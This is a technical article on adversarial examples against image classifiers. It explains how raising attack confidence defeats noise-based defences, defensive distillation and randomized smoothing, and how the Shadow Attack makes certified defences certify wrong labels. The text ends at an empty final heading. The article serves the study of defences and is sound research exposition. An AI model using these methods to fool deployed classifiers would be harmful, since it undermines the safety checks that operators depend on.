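# High-confidence adversarial examples and why noise-based defences fail against them

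## What are high-confidence adversarial examples and noise-based defences?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The input is usually a photograph, and the attacker changes its pixel values by amounts that a person would not notice. A network that correctly labelled the original photograph as an ostrich may then label the altered one as a vacuum. Researchers have proposed many defences since about 2013. One family uses noise, because a small error in the image or in the network's arithmetic often returns the altered input to its correct class.

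To make a high-confidence adversarial example, an attacker keeps altering an image after the classifier's label changes, until the wrong class's score inside the classifier exceeds the others by a wide margin. This margin makes the correct label harder to restore.

### Logits, margins and distances

A classifier takes an input, here usually an image in the form of a long list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this in two steps. Its layers first compute one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A final function, the softmax, then turns the logits Z₁ to Z_K of the K classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

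softmax(Z)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Z_K))

People read these numbers as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability.

Suppose a network with three classes receives a picture of a cat and computes logits of 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for fox, so it labels the picture cat. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest logit of any other class, here 9 − 4 = 5. If someone gradually changes the picture so that the cat logit falls and the dog logit rises, the margin shrinks to zero and then the label switches to dog. The inputs at which two classes tie for first form the decision boundary between them.

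The margin measures how far inside a class an image lies, in logits. Distortion measures how much the attacker changed the image, usually as a norm of the difference between the original and the altered version. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white produces an L2 distortion of 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that pushing handwritten digits from the MNIST collection into a randomly chosen wrong class took a mean L2 distortion of 1.76. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 0.33 was enough, which is invisible when spread over about a thousand pixels.

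### Why the softmax hides depth

With two classes, the softmax probability of the winning class depends only on the margin m and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). It rises quickly as m grows, then levels off near 1.

| Margin in logits | Probability of the winning class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |
| 20 | 99.9999998% |
| 70 | 100% to 28 decimal places |

The usual 32-bit number format already rounds the probability to exactly 1 at a margin of 20, so adversarial examples with margins of 10 and 70 look alike if you see only their probabilities. But a disturbance that reduces the margin by 15 logits changes the first example's label and leaves the second 55 logits inside the wrong class.

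With more classes, the effect requires a slightly larger margin. Among a thousand classes, a margin of 10 guarantees only 95.7% confidence, which occurs when all the losing classes tie for second place. At a margin of 20, the number of classes makes almost no difference.

This is why work on attack confidence reports logits or something computed from them, though the measure varies. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses the Z-score of the largest logit, which is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the mean. A Z-score of 12 can't be compared directly with a margin of 12, and a margin of 12 means different things on two networks whose logits have different typical sizes.

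### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its elastic-net variant

The attack that gives the attacker direct control of the margin comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and t the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attack searches for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared distortion. The second is a penalty for not yet being in class t, and c sets the relative weight of the two. The function f subtracts the target's logit from the largest logit among the other classes. This difference is positive while the attack is failing and negative once it has succeeded. The outer maximum keeps f from falling below −κ, where κ (kappa) is the confidence parameter.

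In the cat picture example, with dog as the target, f starts at 9 − 4 = 5. With κ = 0, gradient descent changes the pixels to reduce f, which reaches its floor of 0 when the dog logit equals the cat logit. Raising the dog logit further no longer lowers the loss, but extra distortion still increases it. The search therefore settles at the decision boundary, on the least distorted image that counts as a dog. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the results low-confidence adversarial examples.

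With κ = 40 the floor is −40, so the penalty keeps falling after dog draws level and flattens only when dog leads by 40 logits. The attack must therefore lower f by 45 logits instead of 5. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example. If that trend continued, the new adversarial example would lie nine times as far from the original image as the first one. This is a crude estimate, because the optimiser can choose a better direction for the larger change.

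The floor also limits unnecessary distortion. Without it, f would keep falling as the target's lead grew, and the attack would keep adding distortion to extend that lead beyond what the attacker asked for. Because of the floor, κ sets the minimum lead, and the search gains little by exceeding it.

Three details help make the attack reliable. The search runs over a new variable w, with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), so pixel values always stay between 0 and 1. A binary search finds a suitable c, since too small a value leaves the label unchanged and too large a value gives an image further from the original than necessary. And f uses logits, which change more steadily than the softmax outputs used in earlier attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a softmax-based loss averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, so no single c could balance the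 two terms over the whole range.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, kept this f and changed the price of distortion. Their elastic-net attack minimises

c · f(x′) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

When β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner attack. A positive β adds an L1 penalty, which favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. At each step, the algorithm restores any pixel that has moved by β or less to its original value and moves the remaining pixels β closer to theirs. The parameter κ plays the same role in both attacks, so studies of high-confidence attacks tend to use them side by side.

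Other attacks have no such setting. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as fixing a distortion budget in advance and maximising the classifier's error within it. Nothing makes PGD stop at the decision boundary, so its examples can end up deep in the wrong class even though the attacker didn't choose how deep.

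### Confidence, distortion and success rate

People who call an attack "strong" often conflate three quantities that can vary independently. Confidence is the margin by which the classifier scores the wrong class above the others. Distortion is the size of the change to the image. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong label, by any margin.

Chen and colleagues' comparison on MNIST shows that distortion can vary while the confidence setting stays fixed, here at κ = 0. The Carlini-Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack both succeeded on 100% of images. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a mean L1 distortion of 22.46 and a mean L2 distortion of 1.97. The elastic-net attack, in the setting that most favoured low L1 distortion, had means of 14.11 and 2.21, so which attack had the smaller distortion depends on the norm. Larger distortion did not mean a higher success rate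 either. The single-step fast gradient method, in its L2 form, succeeded on 34.6% of the same images, and its successes had a mean L2 distortion of 3.28.

Raising κ increases both confidence and distortion, though not in a fixed proportion. Samavatian and colleagues show one image attacked at several strengths. The distortion is low at a Z-score of 4.18 and higher at 12, though still imperceptible to the naked eye. It grows significantly beyond 12. This is only one image, but it shows that an attacker can raise confidence considerably before a person would notice anything wrong.

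Raising κ can also make an attack less successful. Chen and colleagues noticed that when κ is too large, the optimiser may fail to find any image that satisfies it. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) found a related limit in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. They attacked a network that rates how clearly an object shows up in a CT scan, and the success rate stayed nearly constant only up to a κ of about 0.5. They attributed the plateau to the attack's examples already having a larger margin than small values of κ required. This 0.5 is on a different scale from a κ of 40, because their network produces a single score between 0 and 1, from which they constructed stand-ins for logits.

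### Where the confidence parameter came from

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks and described control over confidence as a side benefit. They used that control against defensive distillation, a defence that doesn't use noise and that looked very good in 2016. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Distillation divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before they enter the softmax. The defender trains a first network this way and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. During training, the second network has to make its logits about T times larger to compensate for the division, and they stay that large when T is set back to 1 for use. Carlini and Wagner measured a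 mean L1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a network distilled at T = 100.

This defence relies on softmax saturation. With logits of that size, the winning class gets a probability of practically 1, the others get practically 0, and the gradient is so small that a 32-bit number rounds it to zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the softmax output therefore gets no usable direction. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) defended the method on the ground that it mitigates two older attacks, the fast gradient sign method and an iterative one that changes a few pixels at a time. That was correct, but the protection didn't extend to modified or newer attacks. Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) shrank the softmax inputs again and made two minor changes to a standard attack, which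 then succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their logit-based L2 attack later succeeded on every image, with a mean distortion of 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 for the undefended network.

High-confidence examples also let an attacker fool a defended network without using its gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network also fools another trained separately. Carlini and Wagner suspected that the more strongly the first network misclassifies an example, the more likely the example is to transfer. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the data, attacked the first with κ between 0 and 40, and tested the resulting examples on the second. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When the second network was distilled, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

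Chen and colleagues repeated the transfer to a distilled network and got somewhat lower success rates. At κ = 0, almost no examples transferred. The Carlini-Wagner attack peaked at nearly 88% at κ = 40, and the elastic-net attack at nearly 99% at κ = 50. An iterative gradient attack without a confidence parameter stayed below 2%. Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the second network chose the attacker's target class, which is stricter than accepting any wrong label and may partly explain the lower rates. In both experiments, raising κ above 0 increased transfer by roughly the same amount.

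An image's margin can never exceed the L1 norm of its logits. That norm averaged 5.8 on the images Carlini and Wagner measured, so the average margin on those images was at most 5.8. If their transfer networks were similar, a κ of 20 or 40 gives an adversarial digit a margin for the wrong class several times larger than an ordinary digit's margin for its own class.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces maximum-confidence attacks to work on adversarial machine learning from before 2014. According to the paper, minimally altered examples are good for finding out how sensitive a classifier is, but maximum-confidence ones are better for testing its security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary.

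### Where the noise goes in, and what it is for

A noise-based defence perturbs the input or the computation to try to disrupt the attack. "Noise" here includes both random changes and fully predictable ones, such as blurring an image or saving it as a compressed JPEG file.

Noise is easiest to add to the input, because the classifier itself stays unchanged. A defender can also disturb the activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, is normally a training aid, but one of the detectors in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study leaves it on when the network is in use. Other defences alter the weights, the network's stored parameters. The 2-in-1 accelerator, a design that Samavatian and colleagues tested, switches the weights between 12 levels of numerical precision, while their own system, DNNShield, ignores a random selection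 of weights on each run. Errors can also come from the arithmetic, as in Defensive Approximation, where approximate multiplier circuits return slightly wrong products. Rounding, approximate multiplication and low-voltage faults are forms of incidental noise, meaning error that comes with the hardware and isn't tuned to the attack.

These defences also differ in whether they aim to correct an attacked input or only detect it. Correction, or full recovery, means that the defended classifier returns the original, correct label. Detection means only that the defence flags the input as attacked. Suppose the attacked cat picture is classified as a dog, and adding noise changes the label to fox. The defence has detected the attack because the label changed, but it hasn't corrected the label. Samavatian and colleagues built this test for several existing defences by running the plain and noisy networks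 on the same input and raising an alarm if the labels differed. Under this rule, every corrected example is also detected, so the detection rate is at least as high as the correction rate. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show that a defence recovers correct labels.

Detection can also raise false alarms, because noise sometimes changes the label of a benign image. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector is useless if it catches every attack by flagging every image, and they estimate that a practical defence would need a false-alarm rate well below 1%. Even after flagging an image, the system still has no label for it.

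### What the attacker knows

The same defence can look excellent or worthless depending on what its evaluators let the attacker know. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors separates three cases. An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence exists and attacks the bare classifier. A black-box attacker knows what kind of defence is in place and how its owner trained it, but has no access to the trained detector or to the exact training data. A white-box attacker knows all of it, parameters included. (A later version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* calls them zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries.)

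An oblivious attacker is unaware only of the defence, and may well have every weight of the undefended classifier and can set κ as high as the optimiser allows. Raising κ therefore makes an attack stronger without making it adaptive. Even oblivious attacks made six of the ten detectors significantly less effective than their inventors believed, though they did not break them completely.

The black-box attacker relies on transfer. They train a substitute for the defended network on separate data, build high-confidence examples against the substitute, and send them to the defended network.

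An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, trains the network with an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, it detected Carlini and Wagner's attack well when the attack did not account for the detector. When they ran the same attack directly on the defended network, they succeeded every time, and the mean distortion rose by only 10%. Adaptive attacks defeated all ten detectors. Randomness in a defence makes attacks harder, and the standard response is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws. If a defence's errors are a fixed function of the input, the attacker can reproduce them without this averaging.

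Evaluations can be more or less adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive evaluations. The designers had often reused a successful attack on an earlier defence without tailoring it to their own. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still calls for testing a detector against both standard and adaptive attacks before accepting the evidence for it.

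## Why does noise undo weak attacks but not strong ones?

Noise works well against attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They counted any wrong label as a success, tuned both attacks to keep the distortion small, and did not adapt them to the defence. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on both datasets. Disturbing the attacked images before classifying them raised accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on ImageNet. The same classifiers scored 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images, so the best disturbances restored roughly nine tenths of the lost accuracy.

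The type of disturbance made little difference to accuracy. Dziedzic and Krishnan compared Gaussian and uniform noise with three forms of compression, which discard high frequencies, reduce the number of colour levels, or rebuild the image from its largest singular-value components. When they plotted accuracy against the L2 length of the disturbance, the curves were very similar and peaked at about the same length. They also tested these five methods and Laplace noise on one ImageNet image. All six recovered the correct label, although the sizes of their pixel changes were distributed very differently.

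Compression did not do clearly better than random noise, which counts against the idea that these defences work by removing the attacker's pattern from the image. Compression discards fine detail and might remove some of that pattern, while random noise only adds a second change on top of it.

The noise also moves the image much further than the attack did. Dziedzic and Krishnan point out that it can still restore the original label despite this larger distortion.

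### Why classifiers tolerate so much random noise

Part of the reason is that almost none of a random change is in the direction that affects the label. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's d pixel values. The noise has a total length of about σ√d, but only movement at right angles to the boundary can change the label. The noise typically moves the image by σ in that direction, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into it.

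A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so √d is about 55. A clean image might lie 0.33 from the boundary, the mean distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed on CIFAR-10. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, nearly 17 times that distance, but it moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 0.1. The boundary is therefore 3.3 standard deviations away, and the noise carries the image across it about once in 2,000 draws.

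*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a general version of this. With high probability, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the label. The result is exact up to constants for flat boundaries and extends to curved ones if the curvature is small enough. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √d scaling for linear classifiers under Gaussian and uniform noise.

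The theory predicts that the smallest successful change within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace will be √(d/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network. When m was a hundredth of d, the average length was 4% to 10% above the prediction. For purely random noise on ImageNet, the factor √d is about 400.

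Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured the same gap by direct sampling. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes, then searched for a small adversarial change to each image. When they found one, they also tried 2,000 random changes on that image. The table gives the share of these vulnerable test images for which at least one random change altered the label.

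| Maximum length of the random change, relative to the adversarial one | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

On two ImageNet networks, random changes up to 10 times as long as the adversarial ones altered the label of only 2.5% of the vulnerable images on one network and 1.4% on the other. The theory predicts more tolerance of random changes on ImageNet because its images have about 150,000 pixel values.

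Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for the flat case. If an image lies at distance b from a flat boundary and the random change comes from a ball of radius r, the probability of crossing is at most

½ (1 − b²/r²)^(d/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and r = 10b, this probability is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should change the label of at most 0.02% of images. The measured figure was 40.57%. This may be because the boundaries of real networks curve, or because the gradient attack didn't find the nearest point on the boundary, which would make b too large. A flat boundary would give a rate like this if the true distance were about 0.6 times the measured one, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the boundaries curve.

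A clean image tolerates noise because it lies some distance from the boundary, even if that distance is small. An attack at κ = 0 removes this protection by leaving the image almost on the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which typical images lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and there the probability that noise changes the label no longer falls towards zero. A barely successful adversarial example is similarly close to the boundary. The same noise can therefore leave the label of a clean cat picture unchanged but stop an attacked one from being classified as a dog.

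### Gradients and Hessians around attacked images

Dziedzic and Krishnan looked for this instability directly. They start from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and its bending there. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to one class, then for a small change ε

p(x + ε) ≈ p(x) + εᵀ∇p(x) + ½ εᵀ∇²p(x) ε

The gradient ∇p lists the slope in each pixel direction. The Hessian ∇²p, a d × d matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope changes. A change of length ‖ε‖ can raise p by at most ‖ε‖ times the length of the gradient, plus ½‖ε‖² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. If either the gradient's length or this eigenvalue is large, a small disturbance could alter the prediction.

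In one experiment, the correctly classified images among 1,000 from CIFAR-10 were attacked at κ = 0, and the gradient of the loss was computed for each of the ten classes. For 99% of the clean images, the class with the smallest gradient was the one the network had predicted. This was true of only 1% of the attacked images. When Gaussian noise was added to the attacked images, the gradient for the wrong class grew, the gradient for the original class shrank, and the images soon returned to the correct class. With much more noise, the predictions became random. In a separate measurement on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was on average about ten times greater for attacked images than for clean ones.

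The class with the smallest gradient differed from the predicted class more often when the attack's distortion was low. Targeted attacks left smaller gradients for the wrong class than untargeted attacks did, and noise recovered fewer of the targeted images. Increasing κ also reduced the gradients and raised the wrong class's probability, though Dziedzic and Krishnan call these results inconsistent because the highest κ didn't always give the highest probability.

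These measurements fit the idea that weakly attacked images are unstable, but much of the effect could come from the softmax. With two classes and a margin m, the loss for the predicted class is log(1 + exp(−m)). Its gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −1/(1 + exp(m)). This factor is 0.5 in magnitude at the boundary and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so a confident prediction has a smaller loss gradient than one near the boundary, even if the logits slope equally steeply in both cases.

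The Hessian has the same problem. Even if the logits were perfectly linear and the boundary perfectly flat, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian would be about 38 times greater at a margin of 0 than at a margin of 5. You would therefore expect a tenfold difference between attacked and clean images simply because the attacked ones are near the boundary. You can't use that difference to determine whether the boundary is curved, which the following argument depends on.

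### With a flat boundary, the vote cannot recover the label

The derivations here and under the next heading are illustrations, with invented numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose an attack has pushed an image a distance b beyond a flat boundary, and the defender adds Gaussian noise of spread σ. The image returns to its original side only if the noise moves it back by more than b at right angles to the boundary. The noise in that direction follows a normal distribution with spread σ, so the probability of return is

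Φ(−b/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the image lies exactly on the boundary, this is 50%. At b = σ it is 15.9%, at b = 2σ it is 2.3%, and at b = 3σ it is 0.13%.

Stronger noise raises the probability that the image returns to its correct class, but never above one half. For any σ, the noise is as likely to push the image deeper into the wrong class as to push it back, and some of the pushes back are too short. The wrong class therefore wins a majority vote over many noisy copies. Randomized smoothing is a defence that takes such a vote using Gaussian noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that if the underlying classifier is linear and has two classes, the vote agrees with the classifier's own label at every input and every noise strength.

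With more than two classes, other labels can take votes from the wrong class, so the original class might win with less than half of the votes. But if the boundary between the original and the wrong class is flat, the original class outscores the wrong one on at most half of the noisy copies. A single noisy copy therefore has at most a 50% chance of receiving the correct label.

Dziedzic and Krishnan recovered about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above that limit, and another of their experiments conflicts with it more sharply. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, passed each one through uniform noise many times, and took the most frequent label. Sixteen passes gave a relatively strong defence, and 128 passes at the best noise level brought accuracy within 3 percentage points of the clean accuracy of about 93.5%. A vote amplifies whichever label is ahead. If the correct label had won, say,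 45% of the draws and the wrong label 55%, voting would have driven the recovery rate towards zero. The recovery rate improved, so for most of these images the correct label must already have been the most common one under noise.

### A curved boundary can explain the recovery

Now let the boundary bend. Write m(x) for the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the original class, and assume that these are the two highest, so that m is the margin of the attacked image. Let g be the gradient of m at the attacked image and H its Hessian. For noise ε,

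m(x′ + ε) ≈ m + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

Now average over the noise. The slope term gᵀε averages to zero, because noise pushes uphill as often as downhill. The bending term doesn't, because a curve that bends downwards does so on both sides. Its average depends only on the trace of H, written tr H, which is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixel directions. The mean margin under noise is

m + (σ²/2) tr H

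If tr H is negative, noise lowers the wrong class's lead on average. The vote returns to the original class only if this shift exceeds m, which requires

σ > √(2m / |tr H|)

A negative trace means that the attacked image sits in a bulge in the wrong class's region, and the original class's region curves around it. Small steps from the image lead out of the bulge more often than further into it.

With tr H = −400, undoing an attack with a margin of 2 requires σ = 0.1, and a margin of 20 requires σ = 0.32. The required noise grows with the square root of the margin, so a tenfold margin needs a little over three times the noise. But the classifier must still recognise the image through that noise. If it can do so only up to σ = 0.15, the largest available shift is 4.5 logits, and noise cannot undo attacks with larger margins. The range of useful noise strengths, called the recovery window, therefore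 narrows and finally closes as the attack gets stronger.

The same approximation gives a probability of return for a single draw. If the bending is spread over many directions, its contribution hardly varies from draw to draw, and most of the variation comes from the slope, with a spread of σ‖g‖. The probability is then about

Φ( (σ²|tr H|/2 − m) / (σ‖g‖) )

With tr H = 0, this becomes the flat-boundary formula, because m/‖g‖ is then the distance b. The table uses σ = 0.15 and a slope of 10 logits per unit of distance.

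| Margin of the attacked image | Chance of return, flat boundary | Chance of return, tr H = −400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 95.2% |
| 4.5 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

With the curved boundary, noise almost always restores the correct label after a weak attack and almost never after a strong one, and most of the change happens over a few logits of margin. Taking a vote over many noise draws would make the change sharper, restoring the label when the margin is below 4.5 and failing when it is above.

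A trace of −400 requires only slight curvature in any one direction. If all 3,072 pixel directions of a CIFAR-10 image contribute equally, each has a second derivative of −0.13. Noise with σ = 0.1 then lowers the mean margin by 0.00065 logits per direction, or 2 logits in total.

The effect is also hard to see in a picture of the boundary. Noise at σ = 0.1 moves the image about 5.5 units sideways, and with a slope of 10, the boundary has to bend by only 0.2 over that distance to cancel a margin of 2. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of real decision boundaries and found them nearly straight except where several classes meet, but a boundary with such a slight bend would also look nearly straight.

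The approximation leaves out a good deal:

- A Taylor expansion is reliable only close to its starting point, and noise of length 5.5 goes far beyond an attack of length 0.33. Many image classifiers are also piecewise linear, so their logits bend only at kinks and have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere else. For such a network, tr H has to stand for the average bending over the whole region that the noise reaches.
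- The calculation keeps tr H fixed while the margin grows. A stronger attack moves the image to a different place, where the boundary may bend less or in the other direction. Dziedzic and Krishnan's Hessian measurements don't settle this, because they report the largest eigenvalue, and a matrix with a large positive eigenvalue can have a trace of either sign.
- A vote depends on which class leads in most draws, while the formula describes the mean margin. The two can disagree if a few directions bend much more than the rest.
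- Strong noise can send an image to a third class. The original class may then overtake the wrong one without winning the vote.
- Compression changes an image in a fixed way, so its slope term doesn't average to zero. It could lower the margin without any bending at all.

The curved boundary is an inference from the recovery rates. It explains why rates can exceed one half, which a flat boundary can't explain, and why recovery is lost at high margins. The value of −400 is not based on any measurement.

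### The noisy classifier has its own boundary

We can also explain the difference between weak and strong attacks by treating the classifier and the noise as one new classifier, whose label is the result of the vote. This smoothed classifier has its own decision boundary, and Cohen and colleagues proved a lower bound on an input's distance from it.

Suppose that under noise of spread σ the most common label comes up with probability p₁ and the second most common with probability p₂. Then the vote returns the same label for every input within an L2 distance of

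R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The radius grows with the noise strength and with the agreement among the noisy copies.

To prove the two-class case, Cohen and colleagues suppose that an attacker shifts the input, and with it all the noisy copies, by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p₁ before the shift, they look for the one that gives it with the lowest probability afterwards. This worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and after the shift it gives the top label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ). Every other classifier gives it with at least that probability, so the top label keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The general formula reduces to this bound when p₂ = 1 − p₁.

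If σ = 0.25 and the noisy copies of a clean image get the correct label 99% of the time and one other label 1% of the time, R is 0.58. An attack of length 0.33 may fool the underlying classifier, but it can't change the vote. Cohen and colleagues describe this as large random changes drowning out a small adversarial one. If an attacker raises κ until the distortion exceeds 0.58, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

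Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, express the same weakening in terms of single draws. If an attack moves the input by an L2 distance a, the probability of any label under Gaussian noise can change by at most

2Φ(a/2σ) − 1

For σ = 0.25, an attack that moves the image a distance a can lower the noisy classifier's chance of getting it right by at most 8 percentage points at a = 0.05, 49 points at a = 0.33 and 95 points at a = 1. If the classifier gets the clean image right 95% of the time, it must still get the attacked one right at least 87% of the time at a = 0.05, but the bound guarantees almost nothing at a = 1. These figures don't predict recovery rates, because a particular attack may do less damage than the bound allows.

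This fits with the flat boundary, since Cohen and colleagues show that for a two-class linear classifier, R is exactly the distance from the input to the classifier's boundary. Any attack that fools the classifier has already gone further than R, so smoothing can't undo it. Noise can restore a label only where the smoothed boundary lies further from the clean image than the original boundary does. Even there, it undoes only attacks weak enough to stop between the two boundaries, because a strong attack crosses both.

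In practice, the theorem also depends on the classifier labelling noisy copies of the clean image correctly, which an ordinary classifier may not do. Cohen and colleagues note that an image with fairly strong Gaussian noise hardly resembles anything in a normal training set, so they train the underlying classifier on noisy images. The best certified results on ImageNet were still modest in 2019. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of clean images, and for 49% it was correct with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. A radius of 3 required σ = 1, which lowered accuracy on clean images to 44%, and only 12% were classified correctly with that radius guaranteed.

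### A guarantee for the wrong label

The theorem assumes only that one label is more common than the others under noise, so it applies equally when that label is wrong.

Take an attacked image that lies so deep in the wrong class that, at σ = 0.5, 99% of its noisy copies still get the wrong label and 1% get the original one. Then

R = (0.5/2) × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16

Agreement among noisy copies keeps a label stable whether it is right or wrong, so the vote gives the same wrong label to every image within 1.16 of the attacked one. That distance is three and a half times the mean distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier. A defender can't correct the label by changing the attacked image by less than 1.16. Using more noisy copies doesn't help either, because it only estimates the same probabilities more precisely.

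A certified defence reports this radius with the label. To compute it, Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to find a safe lower limit for its probability. The reported radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being too large. If no label has a clear majority, the procedure abstains. A user might reasonably take a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

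The Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), searches for a change to an image that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label to a large batch of noisy copies at once, 400 in the main experiments. This pushes the image far inside the smoothed classifier's region for that label, so the defence certifies the wrong label. In one example, the classifier labelled every noisy copy of an altered black swan image as a hook.

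An attack like this needs a large distortion, so the search penalises features that people tend to notice and doesn't limit the L2 length of the change. One penalty discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, another discourages a large overall change in any colour channel, and a third keeps the changes to red, green and blue similar. Together they produce a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas that resembles soft shadow. This pattern can have a very large L2 length and still look natural. Brightening every pixel value of an ImageNet-sized image by 0.02, about five of the usual 255 steps, already gives an L2 distortion of 7.8.

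The version of the attack that changed each colour channel separately always found an adversarial example on the images where the defence didn't abstain. A stricter version that applied the same change to all three channels succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radius for natural images with the average for attacked ones.

| Images | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
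|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average across classifiers and noise levels. Their results support this on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where the radii are practically equal at σ = 0.25 and clearly smaller for the attacked images at 0.50 and 1.00. These smaller radii are still valid certificates for wrong labels. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

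None of this contradicts Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The certificate for the image falsely labelled hook guarantees that every image within distance R of it also gets that label. The original photograph gets the label swan, so it must be further away than R, and it is, because the attack's distortion was larger than R. The certificate rules out an attack that changed a correctly labelled image by less than R, but not one that made a larger change. A later version of *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) accordingly places these images outside the certificate's adversarial model, but also describes them as indistinguishable from the originals.

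## How much recovery is lost as attack confidence rises?

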